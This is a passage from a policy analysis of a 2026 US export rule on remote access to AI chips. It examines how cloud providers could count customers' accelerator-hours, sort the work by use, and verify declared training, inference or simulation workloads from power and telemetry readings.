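That reasoning applies only partly to due diligence on ordinary customers. A cloud company checks a start-up in Ohio to learn whether that customer could do something dangerous, not to limit Ohio's computing power. The kind of work therefore matters, though potential use is relevant in both cases.

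Hosted models are harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot company is American, rents its chips in Malaysia, and sells access to its model to a business in Shanghai that never controls a chip. BIS refers to data centres that provide "direct or indirect access" to significant computing power "to or for" a listed-country company, and that wording can be read two ways. On a broad reading, the data centre indirectly supplies compute to the Shanghai business because its chips process that business's queries.

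Past BIS policy supports the narrower reading. Wiley Rein notes that BIS long held that hosting software on an American server for foreigners to use remotely was not an export, provided they couldn't download it or receive controlled technology. An online chatbot looks much like this kind of hosted software. In the firm's view, the new rule "materially narrows" the old exemption for remote computing but doesn't entirely overturn it.

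The broad reading would also be awkward to apply. One chip may answer questions from customers in Shanghai and São Paulo within the same second, so the chatbot company would have to work out what share of its machines each customer had used. It could do so from its own logs, but the data centre couldn't from its bills. Counting everything would no longer be easy if the unit were the answers a company receives rather than the chips it rents.

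### The recommender exception

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which predict what product or video a person will want next. In its summary of the rule, BIS describes these systems only by example and reasons that they don't pose the same threat to national security. They run on the same accelerators as language models, and large shopping and video platforms need a lot of them. The exemption depends on the application and doesn't distinguish between training and inference, both of which a recommender system needs.

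BIS has excluded one harmless, commercially important use from the count but still includes others, such as atmospheric simulation, which seems no more threatening than an online shop.

If a count exempts one kind of use, somebody has to find out what the chips are doing, which an all-use count is meant to avoid. Suppose a Chinese social media company rents 5,000 H100s overseas and uses most of them for recommendations. If exempt chips drop out of the total and the company attributes 4,300 to recommendations, the remaining 700 come to 11.1 million TPP and the data centre needs no licence. If it attributes 4,200, the remaining 800 come to 12.7 million and the data centre needs one. The company's bill is the same either way, and the chips it uses for recommendations could train a language model at night, just as the chatbot company's could.

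The due diligence BIS describes in the summary covers the customer's identity and ownership, but even complete ownership information doesn't show what the customer runs. A cautious operator would presumably also want a contract limiting the customer's workloads, regular declarations, or measurements showing whether chip activity matches that of a recommender system. How much proof BIS will accept will probably determine how wide the exception becomes in practice.

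Still, an all-use count with an exception is easier to enforce than a training-only count, because it puts the burden of proof on the companies that want the exemption. Under training-only counting, customers count only once the provider has grounds to believe that they are training, so a provider that can't tell will leave them out. Under the November rule, the chips count until somebody shows that they belong to the exception. Companies that want the exemption therefore have a reason to produce the evidence, and only they have to open their work to inspection, which preserves much of the privacy advantage for everyone else.

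With only one exception, most customers never have to discuss their workloads. If BIS added exceptions for weather simulation, film rendering and drug discovery, each requiring its own evidence, providers would soon be classifying most of what they host.

### Objections and the comment period

BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue the rule without prior notice and comment, as an interim final rule that allowed comments afterward (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write (Stan 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI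 chips in overseas data centres*).

Comments are open until January 19, 2027. No chip maker, cloud company or trade association appears to have published a formal objection by early December 2026, so the industry's case has to be inferred from what its lawyers have written. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites among the issues companies should consider commenting on. It also calls "contestable" some of BIS's assertions about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese-owned companies before the rule existed, when those companies could cite the 2009 opinion.

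Other objections have little to do with counting. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Goujon and Reynolds describe a long-running argument from Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, and others in the industry that tighter controls push China to build its own chips sooner and deprive the United States of the leverage it gets from selling to China. This argument concerns whether to restrict Chinese customers at all, and it would apply equally if BIS had counted only training.

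## The case for counting everything first and sorting by use

The exception for recommender systems in BIS's November rule shows, on a small scale, a compromise that a provider could apply to all its customers. The provider would choose which customers to question based on their total use, then decide how much to ask based on the kind of work they do. Of the four customers, the start-up would get the closest checks, and the climate institute would get few after showing who owns it.

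No published proposal appears to set out the whole scheme, but two papers each cover part of it. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks for every cloud customer and full due diligence above a compute threshold, including a short account of what the customer wants the compute for. They don't lighten the checks for large customers that aren't training. Heim and colleagues explain how a provider could test a customer's claims about its work. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have roughly combined the two parts, but only for the very largest customers.

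### From a declaration to a follow-up

Heim and colleagues give an example of how a provider could recognise frontier AI work, meaning work on the most capable models. The provider first lists which of its hardware configurations, and at what scale, could train a frontier model within reasonable limits on cost and time. Heim and colleagues expect this list to be short because providers tend to specialise in particular chips and server designs. The provider then collects data on known workloads, real or simulated, for each configuration, perhaps pooling it with competitors that offer similar machines. It uses the data to set technical thresholds, or to train a classifier, that can distinguish different kinds of work.

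When a customer requests or already has one of those configurations, the provider makes sure it has verified the customer's identity. It also has the customer declare what they will run and checks the declaration with automated classification. If the result is doubtful, someone follows up.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected frontier training to need tens of thousands of accelerators, so 1,000 H100s would not have been on the list. Suppose the provider sets the threshold at 1,000. The start-up declares pre-training, and the provider's readings should show chips running at a steady rate, regular traffic between servers and little traffic to the internet. The chatbot company declares inference, and its load should rise and fall with its users' daily activity. The climate institute is harder to check because a long simulation can also keep the chips steadily busy. *Hardware-Level Governance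 of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation. The institute might therefore get a follow-up question even though it told the truth.

Heim and colleagues compare the follow-up to a bank asking a client to explain a suspicious payment. They think spot checks may be enough for less risky work, while riskier work may need continuous monitoring. Egan and Heim also want providers to watch for use that no longer matches the stated purpose, such as signs of training from a customer that said it was deploying a model. A provider could then detect, for example, that a chatbot company is training a model at night.

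The process is only partly ready. Ansari rates billing records as deployable now. Workload classification is deployable where customers cooperate, but Ansari expects it to need more engineering before it can withstand deliberate evasion. Customer checks also need improvement, mainly because a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among other providers.

### Filtering by hardware instead of hours

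An all-use count can select different customers from Heim and colleagues' process, because the count starts with hours rather than with the hardware a customer rents.

The difference comes mostly from the network. When many machines train one model together, they have to repeatedly combine the weight adjustments each has computed, which takes very fast connections. A chatbot company can run separate copies of its model on machines that never communicate with each other. If it spreads its 1,000 chips over 125 eight-chip servers in several cities to be near its users, it uses as many accelerator-hours as the start-up but would struggle to train a large model on those machines.

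Egan and Heim call the type of cluster and how its chips are networked a helpful starting point for checking a customer's stated purpose. The customer normally specifies both in its order, so the provider doesn't have to look at code. The cluster-reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 used this kind of filter and applied only to clusters networked at more than 100 gigabits per second.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the hardware. A data centre would divide its chips into small pods and limit how fast data can flow in and out of each one, so that the pods share weight updates too slowly to train a large model together. They proposed this for international agreements, but a cloud provider could offer lighter checks to inference customers who accept such pods. The provider would then depend less on the customer's honesty.

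A hardware filter doesn't help the climate institute much. Atmospheric models usually divide the globe into regions and assign them to different machines, which exchange data along the borders at every simulation step. The institute would therefore want the same fast network as the start-up. Like TPP, a hardware filter doesn't account for how long the customer keeps the machines. Heim and colleagues would use it together with the compute budget.

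### Separate thresholds for inference

A government could instead set separate thresholds for training and inference, but little groundwork exists for an inference threshold. Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the thresholds in the EU AI Act and Executive Order 14110 attach no obligations to inference. Ansari also says that nobody has worked out how customer checks should operate for inference, where the customers may be programs sending huge numbers of small requests. That problem mostly concerns companies that sell access to models, since a provider renting 1,000 chips to a chatbot company has only one customer to check.

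The inference threshold would probably need a different unit from the training threshold. Total operations are a natural measure of a training run because the run ends, but a chatbot may run for years, and even a small service would eventually exceed any limit on its total. Heim and colleagues point out that inference compute reflects how many copies of a model are running and how fast, which suggests measuring the capacity in use at one time. They also list deployment features that a government could use to set thresholds, including scale, the model's access to the outside world and how much it can do without close supervision. A provider can see the scale from its own records but would have to ask customers about the rest.

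Ansari's two papers and the two on cloud oversight propose no number for inference. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that limits only training, which is an extreme case of separate treatment.

### Giving each use a weight

Providers could also count every accelerator-hour but give some uses a lower weight. They would multiply the hours spent on each use by its weight and add up the results. No published proposal appears to recommend this, so the weights and cut-offs in the following example are assumptions.

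Suppose the first filter is a threshold of 500,000 billed accelerator-hours in 90 days, unweighted. A customer running 1,000 chips reaches it in about 21 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 per cent of a threshold, which here would come after about 10 and 17 days. They also suggest that the provider cut off any customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks. All four customers reach it, so they all show who owns them and declare what they run.

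Weights then determine how closely the provider checks the work. Training has a weight of 1, rollouts 0.5, ordinary inference 0.25 and non-AI work 0.1. The laboratory spends 80 per cent of its hours on rollouts and 20 per cent on updating the model, so its average weight is 0.6. Customers with more than 1.5 million weighted hours get continuous monitoring, and those with between 500,000 and 1.5 million get spot checks. For customers below 500,000, the provider only runs an automated test of the declaration.

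| Customer | Billed hours | Average weight | Weighted hours | Checks on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2.16 million | 1 | 2.16 million | Continuous monitoring |
| Laboratory | 2.16 million | 0.6 | about 1.3 million | Spot checks |
| Chatbot company | 2.16 million | 0.25 | 540,000 | Spot checks |
| Climate institute | 2.16 million | 0.1 | 216,000 | Automated test only |

Without weights, all four would get continuous monitoring. With them, everyone but the start-up moves down at least one tier.

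Small changes to the weights would move some companies to a different tier. If rollouts had a weight of 0.65, the laboratory would rejoin the start-up in the top tier. If inference had a weight of 0.2, the chatbot company would drop to the bottom one. Nobody has data that would settle whether an hour of inference is a quarter or a fifth as worrying as an hour of training, so a regulator would have to choose the weights by judgement and defend them against companies that wanted lower ones.

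Weights also bring back some of the incentive to lie about use that counting everything removes. If the start-up called its work climate simulation, it would drop from the top tier to the bottom. A customer that claimed the lowest weight could use just under 5 million hours before its weighted total reached 500,000. At peak speed, that is enough for about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The provider can reduce this risk by applying the weights only after the identity and ownership checks, and only once its own readings match what the customer declared. If they don't match, it can set the weight back to 1 until the customer explains the difference.

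### Exempting scientists

An exemption is simpler than a weight if it is attached to the customer. The provider could confirm once that the climate institute is a public research body and stop asking about its work. None of the proposals discussed here would exempt verified scientific users. Sastry and colleagues come closest by recommending that governance leave out non-AI compute, but that exclusion is based on the work, not the customer.

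A university may have a climate group and an AI laboratory under the same legal name and cloud contract, so an exemption for the university would cover both. An exemption for one named project, with an end date, would be narrower, and the provider could withdraw it if the project's readings began to look like training. The institution would still have to show who owns it, which should be quick for a public body.

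### Objections

Declarations are the weak point because a false one is as easy to make as an honest one, and Egan and Heim concede that a stated purpose "can be difficult to verify in practice".

Still, a declaration lets the provider check whether the readings look like the declared job, instead of having to work out what an unknown program is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried this on one Nvidia H200 running a small language model. Kimpson recorded the current the chip drew while it served the model or sat idle, then had software flag anything that didn't resemble those recordings. The software caught almost all the hidden training, including training Kimpson had disguised, without having seen any examples of training beforehand.

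A dishonest customer could instead corrupt the recordings by training a model while the provider records its supposedly ordinary work. The software could come to treat training as normal and miss it from then on. Running a known training job as a test exposes some of these failures but not all. Kimpson's experiment also used only one chip, and a provider would have to make the method work for a thousand chips and for software it had never seen.

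False alarms matter less in a two-step scheme than in one that reports customers directly. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. In the two-step scheme, a mistake would first lead to a question, which the climate institute could probably answer in an email.

A provider may also not want to catch a customer lying, because renting out 1,000 H100s for 90 days brings in millions of dollars. Egan and Heim describe a similar problem in American banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce a law that required banks to report certain transactions, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting, though customers also became more evasive. A two-step scheme would probably need penalties for providers as well as for customers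 who lie.

Upkeep is another drawback. Heim and colleagues warn that training will look different to a provider as developers change their models and methods, so providers will have to keep updating their tests. A regulator would also have to review the list of hardware, the weights and any exemptions, with companies lobbying over each of them. Supporters can reply that even if the classifier went out of date, the provider would still know from the first step who its large customers were, who owned them and how much they rented.

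Smaller providers may not have the staff for this work. Egan and Heim expected their scheme to affect only a few customers of a few large companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, but they assumed a threshold near the compute used to train GPT-4. A filter of 500,000 accelerator-hours is about $900,000 of rental at $1.80 an hour, and a much smaller cloud company could sell that much. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new requirements could keep small companies out of the market and strengthen the largest providers. They suggest that agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could help by supporting open-source tools. They interviewed six providers, large and small, and learned that companies often already collect the readings that classification needs, but someone still has to investigate the doubtful cases.

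A small provider could skip the sorting and give every customer above the filter the same checks, which amounts to all-use counting. Its chatbot and climate customers would then have a reason to move to a larger competitor that could sort them into a lighter tier.

### Proving use without showing the code

Some customers would be willing to prove what they run but not to let the provider see it. Confidential computing might make that possible. It runs the program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or secretly change. The hardware computes a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program, and signs it so that someone elsewhere can check that it came from a genuine chip. This process, called attestation, lets a provider confirm which program is running without seeing the customer's data.

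The provider can't tell from a fingerprint what a program does, so someone it trusts has to examine the program first. This could be easy for the climate institute if it uses a published, open-source model of the atmosphere. The chatbot company would need an auditor to confirm that its software only answers questions and never updates the weights.

The provider would also need proof for every hour, because the customer could otherwise attest to its harmless work and train a model the rest of the time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a customer could collect a receipt for each job until the receipts account for all its chips' capacity. A company that runs simulations could combine a month's receipts into a single receipt proving that its chips did no AI work. A developer could prove in the same way that it hadn't exceeded a training threshold. In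 a weighted scheme, the provider could give full weight to any hours without a receipt.

Much of the hardware already exists. Nvidia's H100 has a TEE, as do recent data centre processors from AMD and Intel. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that cloud companies were increasingly offering these features, but that nobody had fully validated them in production as a way to prove what a workload was. Two years later, Ansari's *Beyond Training* still rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning the technology exists but needs roughly two to three years of integration or scaling. Cloud companies sell the protected hardware, but the companies that sell access to models don't pass the attestations on to their users.

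Training is harder to prove. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a paper on privacy-preserving training, notes that most widely available TEEs are on ordinary processors, and that it is often impractical to run a large training job entirely inside one. Its method runs the heavy arithmetic on an unprotected accelerator and has the TEE recompute a random part of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) does something similar for fine-tuning and inference. The computer running the model saves fingerprints of its intermediate results, and a TEE later recomputes only the sections an auditor selects. That system lets a customer check the company doing its computing. For due diligence, the provider would check the customer, who would have to agree to run the recording software.

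Confidential computing can also make a provider's job harder. Egan and Heim point out that some cloud companies sell it so that they can't look at a customer's data. A customer could turn on that protection without attesting to anything, leaving the provider with only billing records and whatever it could learn from power use and network traffic.

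## Whether providers can tell training, inference and simulation apart

A two-step scheme works only if the provider can verify its large customers' claims about what they are running, usually without reading their code. Experiments published in 2026 show that software can recognise training quite reliably on a single machine when nobody is trying to hide it. There is much less evidence about customers with 1,000 chips, and very little about simulations like the climate institute's.

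### What the provider can observe

Heim and colleagues list the readings a provider could use. These are the main ones.

| Reading | Does the provider have it? | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | The most computation any job could have done |
| Traffic in and out of the cluster | Yes, and it sometimes bills for it | Whether the machines serve people outside |
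| Traffic between servers | Often | Whether the machines are working on one job |
| Power draw | Often | How hard the chips work, and in what rhythm |
| Chip and memory utilisation | Sometimes | Whether the load is steady or variable |
| Operations by number format | Rarely | Whether the work resembles AI or most science |
| Changes to the weights in memory | No | Whether the job is training |

The last reading would identify the type of work, but Heim and colleagues say that providers can't currently observe that reading. Providers therefore have to infer the type of work from its side effects.

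Some of those side effects are hard to interpret alone. Heavy traffic between servers could come from the start-up's training run or the climate institute's simulation. Internet traffic helps to identify the chatbot company's inference, but a company that uses a model to summarise ten million of its own documents is also running inference and may have almost no outside traffic.

### Why the work looks different

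A model answers a question by making forward passes, in which the chip combines the input with the weights, layer by layer, to produce an output. Training also starts with a forward pass, but the software then compares the output with the correct answer, makes a backward pass to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and updates the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass, as *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) explains.

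Rahman and Tajdari estimate that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass over a batch of text takes 10^15 operations, a training step on the same batch takes about 3 × 10^15, plus a little for the update. They argue that a trainer can't avoid this extra energy use. That is true for a given amount of text, but the provider doesn't know how much text the chips are processing. A chatbot company that handles three times as much text as the start-up would use roughly as much energy, so the provider can't tell from total energy which of them is training.

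The pattern of power use over time is more useful. When many chips train one model, they all compute at once, then pause to combine their weight adjustments. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses earlier measurements of data centres to describe this cycle, which repeats about once a second, with power falling by about 30 per cent during each pause. Because the chips are synchronised, the rises and falls add up across the cluster instead of cancelling out.

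Power use is more irregular during inference. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) describes chips switching rapidly between reading prompts (which takes a lot of computation), generating text (which draws less power) and sitting idle. Different users' requests start and finish at different times, so their peaks rarely coincide. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training left about 3 per cent of power capacity unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21 per cent.

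Simulation is harder to classify, because the data exchanges in an atmospheric model may give it a regular cycle of its own. *Minos* (2026) recorded clearly different power patterns for language-model inference and for LSMS, a scientific program, on the same AMD chip. That is encouraging, but it compares only one program with one model, and the climate institute most needs a comparison between simulation and training.

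A rule based only on how much arithmetic a job does per byte moved to or from memory would also mistake many inference jobs for training. Rahman and Tajdari measured this ratio for 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, nearly all of them ordinary inference, and about 35 per cent fell inside the range typical of training.

Most scientific simulations need greater numerical precision than AI work does. Heim and colleagues include the count of operations at each precision among the signals that could separate AI from most scientific computing. The count is little help in telling AI training from inference, since both can use the same formats. It can also misidentify AI work and simulations, because a developer can run a model in 32-bit arithmetic, as Rahman and Tajdari did in some of their tests, and a simulation can do part of its work in 16 bits. Collecting the count would mean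 unusually close monitoring of an individual customer, which the provider would have to set out in its terms of service.

### What the 95 per cent figure measured

Papers on compute governance have quoted an accuracy of 95 per cent for workload classification, but that figure dates from 2022 and does not measure how well providers can tell training, inference and simulation apart.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released readings from 3,430 labelled jobs on a university cluster of Nvidia V100 chips, which are two generations older than the H100. The jobs ran 26 types of common neural network, such as image classifiers and early language models. The challenge was to identify the network from about a minute of data on the chip's activity, memory, temperature and power. Their best method got 93 per cent right. Weiss, McDonald and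 colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, summarised readings from the whole job instead and got more than 95 per cent right.

All of the labelled jobs were AI training, with no inference or simulation, so the result shows only that software can tell one training job from another. Heim and colleagues describe it correctly, but Ansari reports it as 95 per cent accuracy "in identifying AI training", which nobody had tested on this data.

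The figure may be too high even for the task it measures. Weiss and colleagues divided their data into training and test sets by chip, apparently without keeping the chips from one job together. If a job used eight chips, the software could have been trained on data from six of them and tested on the other two. Heim and colleagues add that researchers in this field mostly ran the jobs themselves, with standard software on a few kinds of machine, so real customers' jobs would vary more.

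In 2022, Tang and colleagues got their worst results from the first minute of each job, possibly because loading data looks much the same for every model. A provider that checked only at the start of a rental would learn less than one that checked later.

### Two classifiers from 2026

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether providers can tell training, inference and other workloads apart. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200, a recent data centre chip. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, including scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering and idle chips. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chip's standard management software already provides, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

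Their classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose answers are combined by vote. It first classifies a job as AI or non-AI, relying heavily on how much memory and power the job uses. If the job is AI, it then classifies it as training or not, using only patterns over time rather than absolute levels. Ignoring the levels makes it less likely to learn patterns specific to one particular chip.

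The classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate when given 30 seconds of readings at a time. It caught 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Its accuracy was almost the same with 5 seconds of readings. When Rahman and Tajdari removed one ordinary workload at a time from the classifier's examples and tested it on that workload, accuracy averaged 97.6 per cent. This average is a better guide to how it would handle a customer's unfamiliar program.

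Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces. The traces covered 17 language models, each doing inference and three forms of training, and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier that sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI work was right 97 per cent of the time on models it had not been trained on, compared with 55 per cent for always answering "training".

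Their results also suggest why training stands out. Updating the weights depends mostly on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory, so the chip's power draw is quieter during the update than during the forward and backward passes. The probe took 10 million readings a second, far more than the classifier needed. Gargiulo and Kulp cut the rate to about 38,000 a second and still got roughly 95 per cent.

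Both experiments provide less evidence about simulation than about AI. Only 65 of Rahman and Tajdari's runs were scientific computing, such as simulating bodies attracted to each other by gravity. Gargiulo and Kulp's non-AI workloads were small routines that ran in a loop, like sorting numbers or multiplying matrices, and one of the 25 was an idle chip. Neither experiment appears to have included a full atmospheric model, which would alternate between several kinds of calculation, write results to disk and run for days.

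The inference half of Gargiulo and Kulp's data was also narrow, because their models only read prompts and never generated text, which takes up much of a chatbot's running time. Reading prompts is arguably harder to distinguish from training than generating text is, because the chip does the same forward pass when reading prompts and when training. But generating text is different enough that a classifier trained without examples of it could make errors that the 97 per cent figure doesn't reflect.

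### Checking the work against a declaration

Kimpson's method needs no general definition of training because it flags anything that doesn't look like the declared work. Kimpson tested it in November 2026 on 23.4 hours of recordings, using a language model with only 168 million weights. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. The software scored each five-second stretch by how unusual it looked compared with recordings of those activities, and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive stretches looked unusual. On the test day Kimpson ran 188 episodes of undeclared training, each from about 5 seconds to 4 minutes long. The software detected all of them, typically within 3 seconds.

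It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. There were no false alarms while it was generating text, though half an hour is too short to rule out a true rate of up to about six an hour. The chatbot company's 1,000 chips run for 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days, so one alarm per 8.8 chip-hours would produce about 245,000 alarms. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but a provider would clearly need a rule for combining alarms across chips before it questioned anyone.

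An alarm from this system means only that the chip did something the customer hadn't declared. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI work, the alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time. If the climate institute declared a simulation and then used the same chips to render its maps, it would set off the alarm even though it had trained nothing.

Customers would also have to declare their work in some detail. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the reference recordings, the software flagged every stretch of it, although reading prompts is half of what a chatbot does. The recordings may also go out of date. In a small side test, the software used recordings of text generation from a single day and flagged 29 per cent of the same activity on other days. Recording over several days largely fixed this. A real chatbot company might run several models, replace them every few months and have traffic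 that varies widely by day of the week. Kimpson did not test how the number of recordings needed would grow with that variety.

Kimpson also tested both published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier. One labelled all of Kimpson's prompt reading as training, while the other mislabelled only 2.4 per cent of it. These results show that a provider can't download a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy and expect the same accuracy on its own machines. They aren't a fair ranking of the methods, because Kimpson's model was much smaller than Gargiulo and Kulp's and the measuring equipment was set up differently.

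### How often a flag would be right

Accuracy is the wrong number for deciding whom to question. The provider needs to know what share of its flags are correct, which statisticians call precision. Precision depends on how common training is among the jobs the provider checks:

precision = (recall × share of jobs that are training) / (recall × share that are training + false-positive rate × share that are not)

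By Rahman and Tajdari's figures, the classifier catches 98.9 per cent of training (its recall) and wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of other jobs (its false-positive rate). If a provider checks 10,000 jobs and 1 per cent of them are training, the classifier flags 99 of the 100 training jobs. It also flags 303 of the other 9,900, so only about a quarter of its 402 flags are right.

| Training as a share of jobs | Training jobs flagged | Other jobs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
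|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 99 of 100 | 303 of 9,900 | 25 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 989 of 1,000 | 275 of 9,000 | 78 per cent |
| 62 per cent | 6,132 of 6,200 | 116 of 3,800 | 98 per cent |

The last row is close to the experiment, where 867 of the 1,404 runs were training. Rahman and Tajdari report a precision of 97.4 per cent. The small difference from the last row probably arises because they scored 30-second samples, and some runs supplied more of these than others. Their classifier is no worse in the first row, but it has many more non-training jobs to misclassify.

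No one seems to have published the share of large cloud jobs that are training, so it's hard to say which row of the table a provider would be in. The share also depends on which customers the provider checks. If it ran the classifier on every customer, including small websites and research projects that rent one chip, it might be near the top of the table. If it ran the classifier only on customers with 1,000 chips or more, training would presumably be much more common. Counting all use first therefore saves work and makes the classifier's flags more reliable, because it removes many of the jobs that would have been wrongly flagged.

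The classifier is much more reliable when it labels a job harmless than when it flags one as training. In the 1 per cent case, it passes about 9,600 jobs as harmless, and only one of those is training. A provider could reasonably accept the chatbot company's declaration after such a result. But accuracy falls when a customer deliberately disguises its training, in some tests to below half, so a harmless label is less reliable for dishonest customers.

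A provider could also adjust the classifier to flag fewer jobs. Rahman and Tajdari expect that providers would want this, to avoid bothering legitimate customers. But if 1 per cent of jobs are training, a provider that wants 90 per cent of flags to be right would have to cut the false-positive rate from 3.06 per cent to about 0.11 per cent without missing more training jobs. Some loss of recall seems inevitable with an almost thirtyfold reduction.

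Watching for longer should help more. A 90-day job contains about 259,000 half-minute samples per chip, and the provider can wait for a pattern before it acts. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues combined five-minute tests over a whole day and had three false alarms in 2,000 days without a large training run. If a provider achieved that rate and caught every training job, about 87 per cent of its flags would be right even if only 1 per cent of jobs were training.

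Real mistakes may not average out so well. If the climate institute's simulation resembles training, it will do so in nearly every sample, and a month of observation would only make the provider more confident in the wrong answer. Longer observation removes random errors, but correcting systematic ones requires asking the customer.

### From one machine to a data centre

The largest server in Rahman and Tajdari's tests had eight chips. The start-up's 1,000 chips would fill 125 such servers, and training on that scale involves network traffic that none of these experiments measured.

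Training is probably easier to detect at larger scale. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised training on several chips more reliably than on one, partly because the traffic between chips is distinctive. Kimpson and colleagues measured a single A100 and found that the training cycle changed its power draw by only a few watts out of about 370. Much larger power swings occur when many chips pause together, so a classifier built on data from one chip lacks the clearest sign of a big training run.

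They propose detecting that sign with a power meter outside the building's computers. Their software looks for a cycle that repeats roughly once a second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down. In simulation it caught at least 96 per cent of training runs in any five-minute period, with false alarms in 1 per cent of periods. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, because detection fell to about a third at one.

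The simulated data centre made detection easier, though, because one job had 90 per cent of the computers' power. If the start-up shared a hall with 50 other customers, a meter on the whole building could miss its cycle among theirs. A cloud company owns the racks, so it can solve this by metering the ones each customer rents. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge another limitation that would be harder to solve. Their method detects a regular cycle, which other work can also have, such as servers that only read prompts, large batches of offline inference and non-AI programs that repeat the same loop.

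That list includes some of the customers a provider would most want to leave alone. A company summarising ten million documents overnight may look as if it is training a model, and so may the climate institute. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training, and named molecular dynamics and financial modelling as likely sources of confusion. Experiments since then have measured false-alarm rates for inference and for small non-AI programs. None of them included a simulation running across several servers, so the rate for work like the climate institute's is still unknown.

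Rahman and Tajdari say they also did not test inference with many simultaneous users, which is how a chatbot company would run it. A service with a million users has a smoother load than one with ten, because the peaks and gaps of individual requests average out. At midday, a busy chatbot's chips could look almost as steady as chips used for training, and the daily rise and fall in use would show only over a day or more of monitoring.

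Companies sometimes run different jobs on the same chip to save money. *Energy Efficient Scheduling of AI/ML Workloads on Multi Instance GPUs* (2026) studies how to do this with an A100, which can be partitioned into several smaller units, and notes that training and inference can share a processor because they need different amounts of computation and memory. The readings for that chip would then mix the two, and the provider might have to report the proportion of each instead of a single label. This should matter less in the higher tiers. Heim and colleagues assume that the largest AI jobs run on machines reserved for one customer, and few customers would partition their chips while training a model on a thousand of them.

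A classifier can work on Nvidia chip models it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight of nine Nvidia models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate every time. It did much worse when they trained it on only one model, particularly if that was a consumer card and the test was on a data centre chip. So a provider needs examples from a range of hardware, which a large cloud company has and a small one may not. Google and Amazon rent out AI chips of their own design, and nobody in these experiments trained a classifier for them. *Minos* suggests that power readings from AMD chips carry similar information, but a provider would have to build and test that classifier itself.

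Access to the chip's counter readings may be the biggest practical obstacle. On most rented machines, the provider runs its own software underneath the customer's and can read the counters from there. On a bare-metal server, the customer installs all the software and the provider controls little except the network and the power supply. Heim and colleagues say that utilisation and precision counters are difficult to collect on such servers. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2 per cent depends on the provider having readings of this kind and being able to trust them.

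The provider could still use measurements taken from outside the customer's machine. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe doesn't need any software on that machine, and a cloud company is free to attach one to its own hardware. But their probe covered one chip, and fitting a thousand of them for a single customer would be a lot of work. Meters on racks would be cheaper, though the only evidence in these papers that training can be recognised at rack level comes from a simulation.

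## How inference and reinforcement learning change the count

Even a provider that could identify every job on its machines would have to decide which ones to count. In 2024, Heim and Koessler could leave out everything after pre-training because it usually took little compute. Developers now divide their chips among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving users. Leaving some of these out can cut a customer's total by more than half.

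### Where AI companies spend their compute

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed for a stock market listing in 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of that year. Most of that went to research and development (R&D), and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers.

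The research group Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic's 2025 split was $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, or about 60 to 40. It derived the inference figure from Anthropic's reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue, and treated all of the remaining $2.7 billion in costs as inference compute.

OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). R&D had a larger share in 2024.

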